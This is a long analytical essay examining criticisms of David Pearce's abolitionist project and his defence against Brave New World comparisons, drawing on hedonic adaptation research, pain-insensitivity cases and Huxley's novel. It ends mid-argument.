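# Criticism of The Hedonistic Imperative and David Pearce's Defence Against Brave New World

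## What does Pearce propose, and would engineered happiness last?

In his manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the British philosopher David Pearce argues that biotechnology should, and eventually will, end suffering in every creature able to feel. He wrote it mainly for analytic philosophers, published it himself on the internet, and has gradually expanded its fourth chapter with replies to objections. Pearce calls the programme the abolitionist project. It covers all involuntary suffering, from agony to everyday gloom, in humans and other animals, including wild ones. He also has a more ambitious aim, paradise-engineering, which would use biotechnology to make lifelong well-being the normal condition. Critics reply that suffering is necessary, that engineered happiness would wear off, or that it would amount to a life of electrical brain stimulation or to the drugged contentment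 of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*.

The manifesto predicts the end of suffering as well as advocating it. Pearce expects the biological basis of suffering to disappear over the next thousand years or so, and predicts that the last unpleasant experience on Earth will be a datable event, possibly a minor pain in some obscure sea creature. He admits that some of the neuroscience is "simplistic to the point of parody". In an interview in *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), Pearce still expected suffering to last at least several centuries, although he now saw a way to reach free-living animals through gene drives, engineered genes that spread through a wild population even when they reduce fitness.

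### Three routes and a preference

In *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), a talk published on his own website, HedWeb, Pearce compares three ways to abolish suffering. Wireheading, the direct electrical stimulation of the brain's reward system, does not lose its effect with use, but Pearce rejects it as a general policy because it makes users insensitive to their surroundings and uninterested in raising children.

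Drugs are the second route. Today's recreational euphoriants trigger feedback mechanisms in the brain that push mood back down. Pearce thinks better drugs are possible, and in the manifesto he cites iproniazid as a precedent. Doctors gave this tuberculosis medicine to veterans at an American sanatorium in the early 1950s. After a few weeks many of the patients became exceptionally happy, though most had not been depressed, and on Pearce's account they developed no tolerance to the effect. This evidence did not come from a controlled trial, and Pearce himself says that most antidepressants only modestly outperform a placebo. He also doubts that even an ardent abolitionist would want to medicate every child from birth for life. He therefore sees drugs as a stopgap and, later, as a tool for fine adjustment.

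Pearce prefers the third route, changing the genes. He starts from people whom psychiatrists call hyperthymic, who are energetic and exceedingly happy by ordinary standards, never manic, and still happier at some times than at others. If geneticists could identify the variants behind this temperament, parents could choose them for their children, perhaps in extra copies. Children born with it would need no medication. Their moods would still respond to events, and tastes could stay the same, so someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven would still do so while enjoying both far more. In HedWeb's *Objections*, one of the later replies, Pearce expects parents to begin with modest increases, since only a minority would at first want a child born sublimely happy.

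Under Pearce's proposal, people would live on what he calls gradients of bliss, states that are all pleasant but vary in degree with circumstances. A setback would feel less wonderful than a success, and that difference would guide behaviour as the contrast between pain and pleasure does now. One objection is that the lesser pleasure would come to feel like unhappiness. Pearce replies that the lesser of two delights need not hurt, just as the lesser of two evils does not become pleasant because someone chooses it.

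### Two arguments for the project

The second chapter of the manifesto argues first from what people already want. In steps, the argument runs:

1. People spend much of their lives trying to become happier or less unhappy, under many different descriptions.
2. Anyone who has an end has reason to take the means that achieve it.
3. Improving the outside world does not bring lasting happiness, because people drift back to their usual level. Changing the biology of mood would bring it.
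4. So, unless some moral reason tells against it, people have reason to change the biology of mood.

The first premise is a mild form of psychological hedonism, the theory that pleasure and pain drive human action. Pearce treats it as a rule of thumb, and adds that a goal people pursue only some of the time is still worth pursuing efficiently. His main evidence is introspection. He says he has never caught himself choosing one option when the thought of the other was clearly more satisfying. He concedes that a chain of argument with such a link looks "extremely weak".

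Even if everyone's introspection agreed with Pearce's, it would show only that people pick the option whose image pleases them more. His argument needs to show that they are seeking a pleasant state of mind. He suggests, for example, that people who die for their country find the image of the sacrifice more satisfying than the image of survival, but they expect no happiness afterwards and get none. *If Psychological Hedonism Is True*, a reply to the manifesto, relies on the same difference between how a choice feels when it is made and how its results would feel. Someone who finds the idea of engineered bliss repellent and refuses it is therefore behaving as Pearce's hedonism predicts, and the argument gives that person no reason to reconsider. The argument still has force for the many people who say they want to be happy.

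The other argument is moral, and rests on negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, or is all that matters. Pearce holds the stronger version:

1. Only the reduction of suffering has moral value.
2. The capacity to suffer belongs to the biology of humans and other animals, so only a change in that biology could end suffering.
3. Biotechnology will make such a change possible.
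4. So people ought to make the change as soon as they can.

For a negative utilitarian, bliss is a means of preventing suffering, since the surest way to keep unpleasant states out of a mind is to fill it with pleasant ones. In the interview with Joy, Pearce adds that boredom, disappointment and even the faintest regret count as suffering, so a strict negative utilitarian should want paradise too. Negative utilitarianism also notoriously implies that a painless end to all life would be better than life as it is, and Pearce worries that discussing it harms the abolitionist project.

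Pearce's case does not strictly depend on negative utilitarianism. Classical utilitarians, who give pleasure the same moral weight as relief from pain, arrive at the same programme and count the bliss as a further benefit. To people who are not utilitarians, Pearce argues that anyone in agony treats it as urgent, and he sees no reason why the agony of others should be less so. Much of the rest of the chapter argues that value is real. Pearce takes it to be a quality of certain experiences, as redness is, and therefore part of the natural world.

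The first argument depends on the claim that social improvement brings no lasting happiness, and the second on the claim that it cannot remove suffering altogether. Pearce draws on the same body of psychology to support both claims.

### The treadmill and the set point

The hedonic treadmill is people's tendency to return to their usual level of happiness after good or bad events. Pearce thinks it explains why lottery winners and newlyweds end up disappointed, and why "environmental reformism of any conceivable kind fails". Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* quotes him as saying that people with the present human genome would suffer even in a new Garden of Eden. But the treadmill also raises an objection to his own plan, since if people get used to everything, they might get used to engineered happiness too.

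Pearce credits the phrase "hedonic treadmill" to the psychologist Michael Eysenck, but Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell had described the treadmill in 1971. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, trace their idea to research on perception. A person who has been lifting heavy weights finds a medium one light, because each weight shifts the standard for judging the next. Brickman and Campbell argued that feelings work the same way. An event pleases people when it is better than their adaptation level, roughly a running average of their past experience, and displeases them when it is worse. The event then becomes part of the average. Pleasure therefore fades, everyone returns to neutral, and only a constant stream of new good things could keep anybody happy. They even concluded that the happiest adults are those who had moderately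 unhappy childhoods.

Brickman and two colleagues published the classic test in 1978. They concluded that lottery winners were no happier than other people and that people with paraplegia were not much less happy. The study's data support these conclusions less strongly than its fame suggests. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) recalculated the difference in *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* and found that the injured group was about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the comparison group, which most psychologists would call a large effect. Also, no one had measured how happy the participants were before they won or were injured.

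Psychologists think the hedonic set point, the level of happiness to which a person tends to return, is partly inherited. Their evidence comes largely from comparing twins. Identical twins share virtually all their genes and fraternal twins about half of those that vary, so a closer resemblance between identical twins suggests a genetic influence. In *Happiness is a Stochastic Phenomenon*, Lykken and Tellegen (1996) used questionnaires from several thousand middle-aged twins. Social class, education, income, marriage and religious commitment each accounted for no more than about 3 per cent of the differences in well-being, while genetic differences accounted for 44 to 52 per cent. After retesting smaller groups 4.5 and 10 years later, they estimated the heritability of the stable part of happiness at close to 80 per cent.

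Later averages for well-being as a whole are somewhat lower. *Genetics, personality and wellbeing* cites a meta-analysis of 13 studies, with more than 30,000 twins, that put heritability at 40 per cent. Bartels (2015), in *Genetics of Wellbeing and Its Components*, found an average of 36 per cent across 30 twin-family studies, whose estimates ranged from 0 to 64 per cent. *Stability and Change in Wellbeing Throughout Adolescence*, a newer study that followed adolescent twins into early adulthood, found heritability of about 50 per cent in the first two waves and 26 per cent in the third, but the age groups overlapped too much to show that heritability falls with age. All these figures estimate how much of the variation in well-being within a particular population is due to genetic differences. A heritability of 40 per cent does not mean that genes fix 40 per cent of anyone's happiness, and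 it does not limit what a new environment could do.

Diener and colleagues kept the idea of adaptation but revised the rest of the treadmill model. Most people's baseline is above neutral; in a large international survey, 80 per cent called themselves very or quite happy. Baselines differ between people, and each person seems to have separate baselines for pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and satisfaction with life. People also differ in how much they adapt to the same event.

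The most damaging revision for Pearce is that baselines can change. In a representative German sample over 17 years, 24 per cent of people reported significantly different levels of well-being in the last five years from those in the first five, and 9 per cent had moved by about two standard deviations or more. Marriage raised well-being only briefly on average. Widowed people took about eight years to recover most of their earlier well-being, and divorce and unemployment also had long-lasting effects. A study of disability followed people in two large, nationally representative panels for an average of seven years before its onset and seven years after. Well-being fell by 1.20 standard deviations among those with a certified disability of 100 per cent, and the panels showed very little adaptation. In the 2007 talk, Pearce relies on studies in which people are typically as happy six months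 after a paralysing accident as they were before. The panels are better evidence because they measured the same people before and after.

Luhmann and Intelisano wrote in 2018 that psychologists widely accept that lasting changes in well-being occur, although most people's levels stay fairly stable. Newer studies examine who changes and after which events. Kubiszewski, Zakariyya and colleagues (2020), in *Resilience of self-reported life satisfaction*, measured yearly changes in life satisfaction among 12,643 Australians over at least eight annual surveys to model why it stays steady for some people and not others. According to a recent summary in *Buffering Effects of Physical Activity on Negative Life Events–Life Satisfaction Dynamics*, people recover from events that their own conduct did not cause, but longer shifts are possible after job loss or divorce. Researchers still disagree about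 whether marriage causes lasting change, though *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* lists it among the causes.

So Pearce's claim that reform "fails" is too strong, at least for reform aimed at misery. The best-documented lasting changes in happiness are declines, and policies that prevent or cushion them would spare people years of unhappiness, which is what a negative utilitarian should want. The evidence for lasting increases is weaker. Diener and colleagues cite exercises that raised happiness for at least six months and an older training programme whose effects lasted a year or more, and they show that rich, stable countries are happier than poor ones. A theory by the psychologist Robert Cummins would explain the imbalance. *Greater Happiness for a Greater Number* describes his view that the mind keeps happiness at around 7.5 on a ten-point scale, much as the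 body regulates its temperature. Bad conditions can overwhelm this mechanism, but once life is tolerable, further improvements don't make people happier. If Cummins is right, reform can prevent a good deal of misery but cannot produce bliss.

### Would engineered gains fade?

Pearce answers the objection that engineered happiness would fade by arguing that a genetic change would move the emotional set point itself, rather than being one more event for the brain to get used to. He compares this to turning the dial on a thermostat, which changes the temperature a room returns to, whereas opening a window cools the room only for a while. The brain's feedback mechanisms would remain, and would return an enhanced person to the higher set point after a setback. An online essay, *against the inevitability of habituation to continuous bliss*, adds that habituation depends on particular cellular processes,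 which engineers might also alter. People with cheerful temperaments provide some natural support for Pearce's reply, since they do not generally sink to the population average over the years. His favourite case is Jo Cameron, whom he describes as a genetic outlier with an unusually high set point. He wants researchers to study such people for hidden drawbacks.

Whether the reply works depends on which theory of adaptation is true, and Pearce's vocabulary makes this harder to judge. A recent essay written with the help of an AI model, *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce’s Abolitionist Project*, argues that he fuses two distinct ideas. The treadmill is the process of adaptation, while set-point theory explains, mainly by genetics, the level to which adaptation returns people. Pearce's standard phrase, "recalibrating the hedonic treadmill", blurs the two, because one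 recalibrates a set point, not a process. The literature review in *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* also treats the set point as part of the treadmill. But at one decisive place in the 2007 talk, Pearce separates them, proposing to leave the treadmill running and shift the set point.

The essay uses the combined idea of adaptation and a genetic baseline in several ways. Pearce dismisses social reform because people adapt to improved circumstances, and he concludes that only genetic change will work because the baseline they return to is genetic in origin. His design for gradients of bliss needs both claims, since people must go on adapting around a baseline that engineers can move. The essay describes a tension here, because the set point has to resist social reform but respond to engineering. This is less of a problem than it looks,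 since a trait can depend on genes and be unaffected by upbringing, as eye colour is. Pearce's difficulty is that the set point has turned out to be only partly resistant to changes in circumstances.

The difference between the theories matters more for the objection that engineered happiness would fade. Brickman and Campbell's original model has no baseline that could be raised. People return to neutral because their standard of comparison follows their experience, so after a lifetime of bliss someone would find ordinary bliss neutral and lesser bliss painful. Gradients of bliss would become the familiar mixture of pleasure and pain, and Pearce's symmetry about lesser delights would fail. In set-point theory, a baseline can stay well above neutral. Most people report being above neutral, which counts against the original model and in favour of the theory Pearce needs. However, a positive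 average is compatible with many bad days, and Pearce promises a life without any.

Twin studies also give only limited support to the genetic half of the case. They relate existing genetic differences to differences in happiness within the existing human range; Cummins, whom the essay cites, puts people's set points between 71 and 90 on a hundred-point scale. Pearce forecasts well-being orders of magnitude richer than today's best moments, and twin studies provide no evidence on whether any combination of genes could produce that. Genes may also affect mood indirectly. Luhmann and Intelisano review a theory that extraverted people experience more good events and neurotic people more bad ones. If that is right, part of the heritability of happiness comes from genes' influence on what happens to people, and the same genetic edit might raise happiness less in a different society.

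Pleasant and unpleasant feelings may not share a single set point. In an Australian panel that Diener and colleagues analysed, unpleasant feelings were more stable over long periods than pleasant ones, and the two could move independently. This fits Pearce's belief that suffering is persistent, but it also means that a genetic change that made people more cheerful might not relieve much of their suffering.

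Once the two theories are separated, Pearce can no longer use his argument from means and ends to present biology as the only way to lasting happiness. People would have to compare the cost, risk and delay of genetic change with those of other means, and the delay would be long if Pearce is right to expect centuries. His moral argument is less affected, because Diener and colleagues offer hope of reducing misery but not of ending it. To show that reform could never abolish suffering altogether, Pearce needs only the simpler claim that humans and other animals inherit a capacity for pain, fear and grief that they would keep in any society. That claim doesn't depend on the treadmill or the set point.

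## Is suffering necessary, and is the alternative only wireheading?

The capacity for suffering may be worth keeping, even if no society could remove it. Critics of Pearce defend it by arguing that pleasure needs pain as a contrast, that pain warns and motivates, and that suffering builds character. These claims need different kinds of evidence, although people often treat them as one. Renstrom (2018) makes all three in *It's the End of the World as We Know It*, an essay against transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology.

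### Does pleasure need pain?

Renstrom writes that sadness makes happiness more powerful, and she asks whether happiness would still be happiness if it were everyone's default state. The idea goes back to Plato, who, according to Henry Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics*, thought that the coarser bodily pleasures are only relief from pain, a neutral state that seems pleasant because of what came before it. In *The Other Side of Happiness*, Bastian (2018) uses a modern version of the argument against Pearce. He argues that a sharper contrast brings greater pleasure, so a hot spa feels better after a freezing pool than after a lukewarm bath.

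Pearce rejects the argument that happiness requires suffering for comparison. Some people live with depression or physical pain all their lives and are never happy, and he thinks it would be cruel to tell them that they don't really suffer because they have no joy to compare it with. He adds that the euphoria of mania doesn't depend on memories of misery, which a manic person may be unable to recall. He compares his imagined descendants to patients with Anton's syndrome, who lose the visual parts of the brain and, on his account, any notion of what sight was. The descendants would similarly be unable to conceive of suffering, and he argues that this would not make them less happy.

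This reply works well for suffering but less well for pleasure. Mania usually alternates with depression, and Pearce himself says sustained euphoric mania without depression is very rare. Most of the people he has in mind have therefore known misery, even if they cannot remember it when they are elated.

Bastian's claim is also harder to answer than Renstrom's, because it concerns the strength of a pleasure, and a pleasure might exist without contrast but be weaker. But his example requires only a difference between two states. Moving from a lukewarm bath to a hot spa is pleasant even though the lukewarm bath does not hurt. People living on gradients of bliss would have such differences, and if Bastian is right, they would need large ones.

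He also cites experimental evidence that pain and pleasure are hard to separate. In two studies, researchers at Ohio State University gave a total of 167 students either 1,000 mg of paracetamol or a placebo, and an hour later asked them to rate forty pictures that ranged from extremely unpleasant to extremely pleasant. Those who took paracetamol gave less extreme ratings at both ends. In one of the studies, students also judged how much blue each picture contained, and the drug did not affect their answers, so it seems to have dulled feeling but not perception. Bastian concludes that reducing pain is just as likely to reduce pleasure, but that goes well beyond what a single dose of one drug can show. In the Australian panel described earlier, pleasant and unpleasant feelings could move independently, which suggests that a more selective change is at least possible.

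Bastian also draws on research into memory. The psychologists Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman showed volunteers pleasant and unpleasant film clips lasting 30 or 90 seconds. The volunteers' overall rating of a clip depended on its most intense moment and its ending, not on its length. Bastian infers that people need lows as well as highs to find their lives meaningful. But the intense moments need not be painful for the finding to hold, and a life of varying pleasures would also have peaks.

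### What the wired rats showed

Pearce's other evidence against the contrast argument comes from rats. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and put each rat in a box with a lever that sent a brief electric current into its brain. Rats with electrodes in certain regions pressed the lever repeatedly, but soon gave up once the experimenters switched off the current. Later researchers found the same behaviour with electrodes in the mesolimbic dopamine system, which Pearce calls the core of the brain's reward circuitry. He reports that rats wired in this way will stimulate themselves for days, in preference to food, sleep and sex, and wireheading is the imagined human equivalent.

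Pearce infers from the experiments that the rats needed no low to enjoy the high, and that they apparently neither grew bored nor developed a tolerance. He uses the second point to answer the objection that endless happiness would be tedious. He argues that feedback mechanisms in the brain produce boredom and that engineers could disable them. In déjà vu a new scene feels familiar, so things can feel new or familiar whether or not they are, and every second of life could in principle feel like a revelation. But that would undermine his gradients of bliss, which depend on people noticing changes. If everything felt equally new, the feeling would no longer help anyone notice what had changed.

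Pearce still thinks wireheading as a general policy is a "dead end", as Martin calls it in *Happiness Becomes You*, a student essay on the manifesto. But he regards it as a legitimate choice for an individual, and as one of very many options. Besides the practical drawbacks, Pearce has a stranger moral reason for not wanting everyone to choose it. He thinks that if suffering exists on other planets, someone ought to find it and end it, and a species of wireheads would never go looking for it.

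A more basic problem with the rat evidence is that lever presses measure how much a rat wants the current, and it may want the current without enjoying it. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, an online essay, collects evidence that the brain's systems for wanting and liking overlap but are separate. Researchers judge whether a rat likes a taste from its reactions, such as licking its lips or gaping. Mice with raised dopamine work harder for sweet food but show no more signs of enjoying it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, find chocolate milk as pleasant as ever. When drugs raise dopamine in humans, the increase tracks how much people want more of the drug but not how much they like it. Rats deprived of salt for the first time wanted a very salty solution they had never enjoyed.

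This considerably weakens Pearce's reading. If the electrodes mainly produced wanting, the experiments showed a craving that does not fade, perhaps with little pleasure in it, and they provide no evidence on whether pleasure needs a contrast or wears off.

The distinction also affects what engineers should build. Pearce proposes multiplying the dopamine cells of the reward system and reducing the inhibition on them. He acknowledges that dopamine is not a "pleasure molecule", and he would also enhance serotonin and the brain's natural opioids. Carrying out only the dopamine part might produce people who want more without enjoying more. A commenter on the online essay suggested stimulating liking along with wanting. The evidence does not rule that out, and it supports Pearce's claim that extra dopamine strengthens motivation. But he can no longer cite the rats to show that pleasure can last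 undiminished.

### Could degrees of pleasure replace pain?

The practical objection is that pain keeps animals alive, as illustrated by a rat that ignores its food. Renstrom extends this objection to low mood, citing a theory by the psychiatrists Anthony Stevens and John Price. They hold that depression evolved to make the losers of a contest accept a lower rank, which spares them further fights they would probably lose. Pearce gives a similar evolutionary explanation but draws the opposite conclusion. He says that sadness and anxiety are often good for a person's genes but bad for the person.

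He also thinks people have been wrong about the need for pain before. Philosophy Now reports that a nineteenth-century professor of obstetrics defended labour pains as "salutary", and that in 1847 a New York medical journal printed the claim that pain was vital to surgery. Anaesthesia refuted that claim, but anaesthetised patients are safe because other people watch over them, and someone alone in a kitchen would need their own warning of injury.

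Pearce offers several substitutes for pain. Robots can already learn to avoid damage, presumably without feeling anything, so people might carry artificial sensors built on the same principle. Or engineers could reroute the nerves that signal injury from cells that produce pain to cells that produce a little less pleasure than their neighbours. An infant would then learn to protect itself by seeking the greater pleasure, which would extend gradients of bliss to physical injury.

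Five years before the manifesto, Mancini's *Riley-Day Syndrome, brain stimulation and the genetic engineering of a world without pain* (1990) proposed the same idea, that a mind capable only of varying degrees of pleasure could achieve everything adaptive that a mind capable of both pleasure and pain achieves. Mancini differed from Pearce about the means. He expected the genetic route to take thousands of years, and urged researchers to develop a brain pacemaker that would work from outside the skull, which he thought possible within a few years. His claim was a hypothesis, published in a journal devoted to hypotheses.

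An example with made-up numbers shows what is right about it. Suppose feelings run from −10 to +10, a burn rates −9, and the relief of taking one's hand away rates 0. The rule *y* = 7.5 + 0.25*x* moves every feeling into the range from +5 to +10, while the rule *y* = 15 + *x* raises every feeling by 15.

| | Present scale (*x*) | Squeezed (*y* = 7.5 + 0.25*x*) | Shifted (*y* = 15 + *x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
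| Burn | −9 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Relief | 0 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Best possible feeling | +10 | 10 | 25 |
| Gap between burn and relief | 9 | 2.25 | 9 |

Both rules keep every ranking, so relief is still better than the burn, and anyone who always picks the higher number will make the same choices as before. Because the rules are linear, this is also true of risks. A one-in-ten chance of the burn, and no harm otherwise, averages −0.9 on the present scale, which is slightly better than a certain nuisance rated −1, and it remains so under either rule. Mancini and Pearce are therefore right that choice does not logically require negative feelings.

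However, the squeezed scale cuts the gap between burn and relief from 9 to 2.25. This would not affect an ideal calculator, but a distracted person might miss the smaller gap, especially if moods also fluctuate by a point or two for no particular reason. The shifted scale avoids this problem but requires pleasures far beyond any that people now feel. Pearce does predict such pleasures, so he is not committed to the smaller gap, though his answer then depends on the most speculative part of his forecast.

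Neither version of the scale settles whether a pleasant signal could be urgent. Pain interrupts people and holds their attention until they act, and it may do so because it is unpleasant, regardless of the size of the change. Martin recognises that someone who received a painless message about an injury would choose whether to respond, while someone in pain is driven to. Renstrom quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, who wondered why evolution did not simply raise "a little red flag" in the brain. His answer was that animals have competing desires, and natural selection favours warnings that they cannot easily overrule. This explains how agony evolved, but it does not prove that designers could find nothing better. Their alternative would also have to be hard to overrule, so a burn that rates 5.25 would still have to make a cook pull their hand off the stove during an enjoyable conversation.

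In a later reply on HedWeb, Pearce admits that his plan for painless substitutes relies on functionalism, the theory that what matters about a mental state is the job it does, and that this theory may be wrong. Detecting injury effectively might always have to feel bad. Some kinds of judgement or self-examination might also require unpleasantness, in which case, he says, the abolitionist project would appeal to fewer people.

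### People who feel little pain

A few people already live with little or no pain, and most of the evidence about them is alarming. Scientific American's *MIND on Pain* describes a boy in Newfoundland who could not take off his shoe because a nail he hadn't noticed had gone through the sole and into his foot. Time's *Unlocking Pain's Secrets* describes a twelve-year-old with deformed limbs and lips bitten raw, who had lost several fingers to crushing or burns. The Scientist's *Life without Pain* quotes an estimate that people who cannot feel pain rarely live past 25. Some of these disorders also damage nerves with other functions, so missing pain may not explain every early death. One of these is Riley-Day syndrome, which Mancini cited as evidence that life can be painless, but it gives little support to the idea that such a life can be safe.

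These patients lack a warning that Pearce intends to replace, so their injuries do not refute gradients of bliss, but they do show how much the replacement would have to do. Nagasako (2003) describes two conditions. In one, patients have difficulty telling one kind of stimulus from another. In the other, called indifference to pain, patients can identify a stimulus that would hurt anyone else but do not respond to it. The second condition suggests that information about an injury protects people only if it matters to them. Pearce's gradients are meant to make it matter through a loss of pleasure, but none of these patients has such a gradient for injuries.

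The most encouraging case is Jo Cameron, the Scottish woman Pearce holds up as a model of a high set point. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues described her in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (2019), after she needed only paracetamol following hand surgery that is normally painful. She had inherited two genetic changes, a common variant of the FAAH gene and a small deletion in a neighbouring stretch of DNA that the researchers named *FAAH-OUT*. Together they appear to weaken FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance in the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained 70 per cent more anandamide than the average of four other people.

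At 70 she scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression. The researchers found her talkative, happy and optimistic, and she said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. She was fit and active and had raised two children. Eating Scotch bonnet chillies gave her only a "pleasant glow". Her case counts against Bastian's suggestion that people who feel less pain will feel less pleasure, and it shows someone can live a long and sociable life with very little pain or fear.

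Her warning system worked badly, though. She had often burned and cut herself without noticing, and sometimes learned of a burn from the smell of her own flesh. By the time she had a hip replaced at 65, the joint had severely degenerated without causing her pain. Her wounds healed quickly, which may have protected her from the worst consequences, but gene editing would not necessarily reproduce that. She also reported long-standing memory lapses, such as forgetting a word mid-sentence. Mice with low FAAH activity show short-term memory deficits too, so the lapses may be part of the condition.

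One patient cannot show what the same genes would do for other people. Habib and colleagues met her because her lack of pain was so striking, and nobody knows how many carriers have fared worse or escaped attention. Her son has the deletion without the common variant, and he feels less pain than most people but more than she does. The researchers also found the deletion in a Colombian man in a genetic database, which holds no information about his sensitivity to pain. Her cheerfulness might come partly from other genes or from her life, and a score of zero for anxiety and depression does not measure bliss. Attempts to imitate the effect with drugs have gone poorly. One drug that blocks FAAH failed to relieve arthritis of the knee, and another caused acute neurological disorder. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) examines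 how the deletion works, but only a larger number of carriers could show whether it makes people happy.

According to Renstrom, Pearce now favours choosing children with low sensitivity to pain rather than abolishing pain altogether. She objects that people would learn to ignore pain if it always felt like a minor daily ache, and the neglected hip suggests that this danger is real. Safety therefore limits how far parents should reduce their children's sensitivity to pain, at least until someone builds a substitute for pain that people reliably obey.

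### Does suffering build character?

Renstrom compares learning to manage painful thoughts with the hours bodybuilders spend at the gym. She argues that suffering gives people insight into life's difficulties, and cites Catholic and Buddhist teaching that treats it as a means of growth.

Pearce replies that suffering is at least as likely to coarsen or crush people as to improve them. Someone in despair finds it hard to care about inner growth or other people. He points to learned helplessness, in which animals that cannot escape something unpleasant become passive, and stay passive even when escape becomes possible. He expects people to develop more when their appetite for life is growing. He also suspects that much talk of growth is consolation after the fact. A man who lost his legs twenty years ago may say that the accident made him an artist, but nobody would accept that bargain in advance,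 with twenty years of suffering included.

The thought experiment shows that most people would not suffer that much for growth, but the growth may still be real, and many people accept lesser suffering for it. The Guardian's *Hedonism is overrated* reports a Yale professor's argument that a good life includes pain, and observes that people often choose hardship, for instance when they get up at night to feed a baby. Bastian thinks that extreme experiences teach people what they can endure.

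Pearce can accept most of this by separating difficulty from misery. He expects our descendants to take on daunting challenges and find them exciting, so they could still train, persist and fail. But they could not have the knowledge of having borne something terrible, which some virtues, such as fortitude in grief, seem to require. Pearce could answer that fortitude is valuable mainly because grief exists, much as skill in fighting fires is valuable because buildings burn. This answer is persuasive to someone who values fortitude for what it achieves, but not to someone who admires it for its own sake.

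Such a person might want to keep the capacity to suffer, and Pearce says nobody is likely to be made happy by force. But he expects that capacity to disappear, and predicts that deliberately re-creating today's range of moods may one day be illegal. If he is right, later generations would not have the choice he promises to people alive today.

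## Does Brave New World show what is wrong with engineered happiness?

The best-known defender of the right to suffer is John the Savage, a character in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932). The novel's World State grows its citizens in bottles and divides them into five castes. Alphas do the thinking, while Epsilons, who are starved of oxygen before birth, do the menial work. Children learn their place from recordings played while they sleep, and nurses use electric shocks to make lower-caste infants dislike books. Nobody marries or raises a family. Adults have casual sex, constant entertainment and soma, a drug that keeps them content. John grew up outside this system, on a Reservation in New Mexico. He tells Mustapha Mond, one of the ten World Controllers, that he claims the right to be unhappy, and he later kills himself.

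Nicol (2007), in *Brave New World at 75*, observes that citing the novel's title has become "almost a reflex" for commentators alarmed by biotechnology. *Who's Afraid of the Brave New World?*, from the technology-ethics think tank IEET, spells out their argument that cloning and genetic engineering will lead to an intolerable society, so someone must stop them. Pearce answers it in "Brave New World? A Defence of Paradise-Engineering", an essay that his collection *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (2017) dates to 2000. He complains that the novel has become a false symbol for every plan to make everyone happy. He also blames it for delaying research and frightening unhappy people away from antidepressants, but gives no evidence for either claim.

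Huxley's fear was narrower than a general fear of engineered happiness. In *Brave New World Revisited*, Huxley (1958) describes a nightmare of too much order, in which regular doses of chemical happiness make servitude acceptable. He thought governments control people more effectively by rewarding them than by punishing them, so happiness in the World State is a tool of government. To use the novel against Pearce, a critic has to show either that the happier people he envisions would be easy to rule in this way, or that something would be wrong with their happiness even if they were free.

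### Contentment, obedience and art

Pearce first denies that the World State is happy. Bernard Marx, the Alpha who brings John to London, is chronically discontented, and his friend Helmholtz Watson feels capable of better things than writing propaganda. The Controllers exile clever misfits to islands. Everyone else still has gloomy thoughts and takes soma to get rid of them. John's mother, Linda, needs up to twenty grammes a day and dies of an overdose. Pearce compares soma to a tranquilliser or an opiate, and says the citizens' emotional range is flattened at both ends. His own plan would raise the hedonic set point from birth, so people would live on gradients of bliss and not need a drug to relieve gloom.

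The novel is therefore a poor picture of what Pearce proposes, but a critic could easily change the example. If the Controllers had a better drug and there were no misfits, everyone really would be happy. Many readers would still find the citizens' lives impoverished, and might think this society worse than the one in the novel, since nobody would be left to object to it.

Pearce's second point is about stagnation. Mond explains that the Controllers hold back labour-saving inventions because the lower castes would be lost without their work. They once tried a society of only Alphas, and 19,000 of its 22,000 members died in a civil war. Pearce concludes that the novel can just as well be read as a warning against suppressing science. He also denies that happiness makes people passive. Enhanced dopamine function, he argues, widens the range of things people find rewarding, so they explore more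 and are less likely to get stuck in the same habits. Rats and monkeys on antidepressants such as Prozac become less submissive. A tyrant would do better to use antipsychotic drugs, which weaken the will and usually depress mood.

Pearce admits that the evidence about submission is not decisive, because properly controlled human studies were lacking. Even if it held for humans, it would show only that happy people are harder to bully. Huxley's rulers seldom need to bully anyone, because their subjects want what the state has conditioned them to want. A confident, energetic person can have manufactured desires too.

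Pearce's own forecasts make this worry more serious. He thinks that if people stop ageing, the planet will fill up and states will have to control who may have children. In "The Reproductive Revolution" (2009), another essay in the collection, he imagines compulsory long-acting contraception and admits that the prediction sounds sinister. He adds that the intrusion need not distress anyone, since a "functional analogue of distress" might be enough. He hopes democracies would supervise these powers. But a state that controls reproduction among people who cannot feel distressed about it is uncomfortably close to the one Huxley described. Pearce needs a reason to think his citizens would resist an unjust rule, and their happiness alone doesn't provide one.

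Huxley also suggests that happy people produce no great art. Pearce replies that the greatness of a work depends partly on the minds that receive it. Present-day audiences admire tragedies about murder and betrayal because their own lives contain so much misery. People with richer emotions might lose interest in those works and make others that they would find profound, though we would find them vapid. He asks whether these future artists would be deceiving themselves, but answers that we cannot know what we are talking about when we ask. At most, this shows that our descendants would not miss the art they had lost, which Mond could also say of his citizens. It does not show that people can make great art without torment.

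Pearce's reply to the charge of amorality is more persuasive. Soma gives people pleasure regardless of what they value or how anyone else is faring. Pearce argues that better drugs, and eventually genes, could help people live up to their values by overcoming weakness of will (what the Greeks called *akrasia*), in which someone knows what is right but fails to do it. People also have second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. A selfish man, for example, may wish he cared more about strangers. Pearce cites MDMA (ecstasy), which can briefly make people more empathetic, as a hint of what safer and longer-lasting drugs might do. A treatment that strengthened a person's chosen commitments would be quite unlike soma. But whether it did good would depend on those commitments, since it would work as well for a fanatic as for a philanthropist.

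### Can anything go wrong if nobody can suffer?

Pearce's boldest argument concerns the fear that any utopia might go terribly wrong. In steps, it runs:

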